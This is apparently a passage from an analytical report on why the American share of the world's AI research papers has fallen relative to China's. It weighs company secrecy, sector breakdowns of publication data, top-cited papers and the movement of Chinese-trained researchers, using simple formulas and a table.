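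### How much company secrecy could matter

Hung blames companies for part of the American decline. He argues that research has moved from American universities into industry labs, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. The claim that research has moved is well supported. Of the 87 Chinese-born researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still working at American institutions, 41 were in companies, and many had moved there from universities since 2019. Testing the rest of his argument requires an estimate of how many company papers could be missing from the data.

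Stanford HAI attributes about 24.6% of American AI papers from 2024 to industry. American companies therefore produced 24.6% of 7.3%, or about 1.8% of the world's AI papers. The gap between the United States and China was 10.5 points. If $s$ is the American share, $i$ the part of it that companies write and $m$ the factor by which they increase their output, the new American share is

$$\frac{s + (m-1)\,i\,s}{1 + (m-1)\,i\,s}.$$

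The extra papers also add to the world total, which is the denominator of the share. With $m = 2$, meaning that every company withholds one paper for each one it publishes, the American share rises from 7.3% to only about 8.9%. For the American share to equal China's, $m$ would have to be about 6.8.

Removing the papers with no known country raises both countries' shares by the same proportion, so $m$ stays at 6.8. The gap is about 27,000 papers a year. Alphabet, by far the most prolific of the frontier labs, averaged about 1,100 AI papers a year over a decade in the Georgetown data. The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 would add less than 0.3% to a year's total, even if a database counted them all.

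Stanford HAI leaves out papers with unknown affiliations when it divides papers among universities, companies and governments, so the 24.6% applies only to papers whose authors' employers are recorded. Company papers may be missing more often than university papers; OpenAlex, for example, held none of Anthropic's. But the calculation with $m = 2$ also covers that possibility, because it gives the same answer whether companies withheld half of their papers or OpenAlex failed to record them.

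Stanford HAI also seems to have changed how it sorts papers. Its previous edition attributed 16.5% of American papers from 2023 to industry, and the worldwide share from universities fell from 84.9% to 68.1% between the two editions, a drop too large to have happened in a year. The case against secrecy is stronger with the older figures, because American companies would have needed to publish about ten times as many papers to match China in 2023.

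### Why the most cited papers are more sensitive to secrecy

If a US lab withheld three excellent papers a year, the world total of 258,000 would not visibly change, but the US count among the 100 most cited papers could fall by up to three. Companies also have a far larger share of the most cited papers than of all AI papers. In 2021 they wrote 48 of the 100 most cited, 17 alone and 31 with universities, while industry accounted for only about 7% of all AI papers in the same edition's figures for 2023.

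By 2023, the number of top-100 papers written by companies, alone or with universities, had fallen from 48 to 32. The fall in company-only papers was not caused by companies adding university co-authors, because the number of joint papers also fell, from 31 to 25. Some of the lost papers may have moved into Stanford HAI's "mixed" category, which includes papers by companies with government or non-profit researchers and grew from 17 to 24. If all seven extra mixed papers had a company author, companies lost 9 places in the top 100 instead of 16.

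Over the same two years, the American count fell by 14. It would be wrong to set the 16 against the 14 and conclude that secrecy explains everything, because another paper takes the place of any that a lab withholds, and the replacement may be American too. If companies lose $N$ American papers from the list and a proportion $q$ of the replacements are American, the country's count falls by

$$N(1-q).$$

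If $q$ is one half, the American share of the list in 2023, losing 9 to 16 company papers would lower the American count by about 4.5 to 8, or between a third and a little over half of the actual fall of 14. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every lost company paper was American and that secrecy was the only reason for the losses. Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu write some of the company papers, and some may have dropped off the list because universities wrote better ones.

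Citation counts can also understate how much less labs are sharing. OpenAI's GPT-4 report was among the most cited AI papers of 2023. Researchers cite such a report because they use or test the model, even though it teaches them little about how to build one. A lab could therefore stay in the top 100 after it stopped sharing its methods. Open-weight releases may increase China's citations, since people who build on a downloadable model have a reason to cite its report.

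### Universities, state institutes and people who stayed in China

China's own growth explains much more of the shift. Stanford HAI's sector figures, applied to each country's share of the world's AI papers in 2024, show which sectors in each country produced the papers.

| Source of papers | Part of the country's papers | Part of the world's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese universities | 54.7% | 9.7% |
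| Chinese government institutes | 25.1% | 4.5% |
| Chinese companies | 18.0% | 3.2% |
| American companies | 24.6% | 1.8% |
| All American institutions | 100% | 7.3% |

Chinese universities alone published more AI papers than the United States. Chinese government institutes, such as those of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published about two and a half times as many as American companies. The split between universities and institutes is uncertain because the sorting appears to have changed, but together they produced nearly 80% of China's output.

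Conference data show the same pattern. Six of the eight institutions with the most authors at NeurIPS 2025 were in mainland China, and five of those six were universities, with Tsinghua University first. In 2023 China also issued nearly four times as many AI patents as the United States. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* notes that a handful of large firms dominate American patenting, while universities are much more prominent in China. Hung credits the growth to sustained state investment under national strategies that gave priority to academic output. Few of these institutions compete with OpenAI or Google for customers, so the commercial reasons for secrecy barely apply to them.

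Researchers moving from the United States to China have contributed less to the change in shares than news stories about famous returnees suggest. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers with first degrees from China who worked or studied at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The returnees were influential, however, and included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI.

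More researchers seem to have stayed in China in the first place. A rough calculation separates this from growth in the number of Chinese-trained researchers. If a proportion $o$ of NeurIPS authors took their first degree in China, and a proportion $r$ of them work at Chinese institutions, then China's share of authors should be about $o \times r$, provided few foreigners work there. In 2019 $o$ was 29% and $r$ was 37%, which gives 10.7%, close to the 11% the Paulson Institute found.

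By 2022 $o$ had risen to 48%. If $r had still been 37%, China's share would have been about 18%. It was 28%, so $r$ must have risen to nearly 60%. On these assumptions, about 7 of the 17 points that China gained came from training more researchers and about 10 came from more of them working in China. The Paulson Institute did not publish $r$ for 2022, but it noted that more Chinese researchers were staying.

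Since then, the proportion trained in China seems to have changed little. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports an Economist finding that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers in China. Chinese institutions' share of authors kept rising, which again suggests that more people stayed. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* makes the same argument using DeepSeek, whose team studied entirely in China. According to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, by 2026 China had more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. A workforce of that size would publish more papers whatever American labs did.

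Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone. These data leave out researchers in China, so they don't directly measure movement between the two countries. Most of the fall also came too late to affect the papers of 2024. If the decline lasts, the American share of papers will probably drop further in the next few years, even if every lab publishes as much as it did in 2020.
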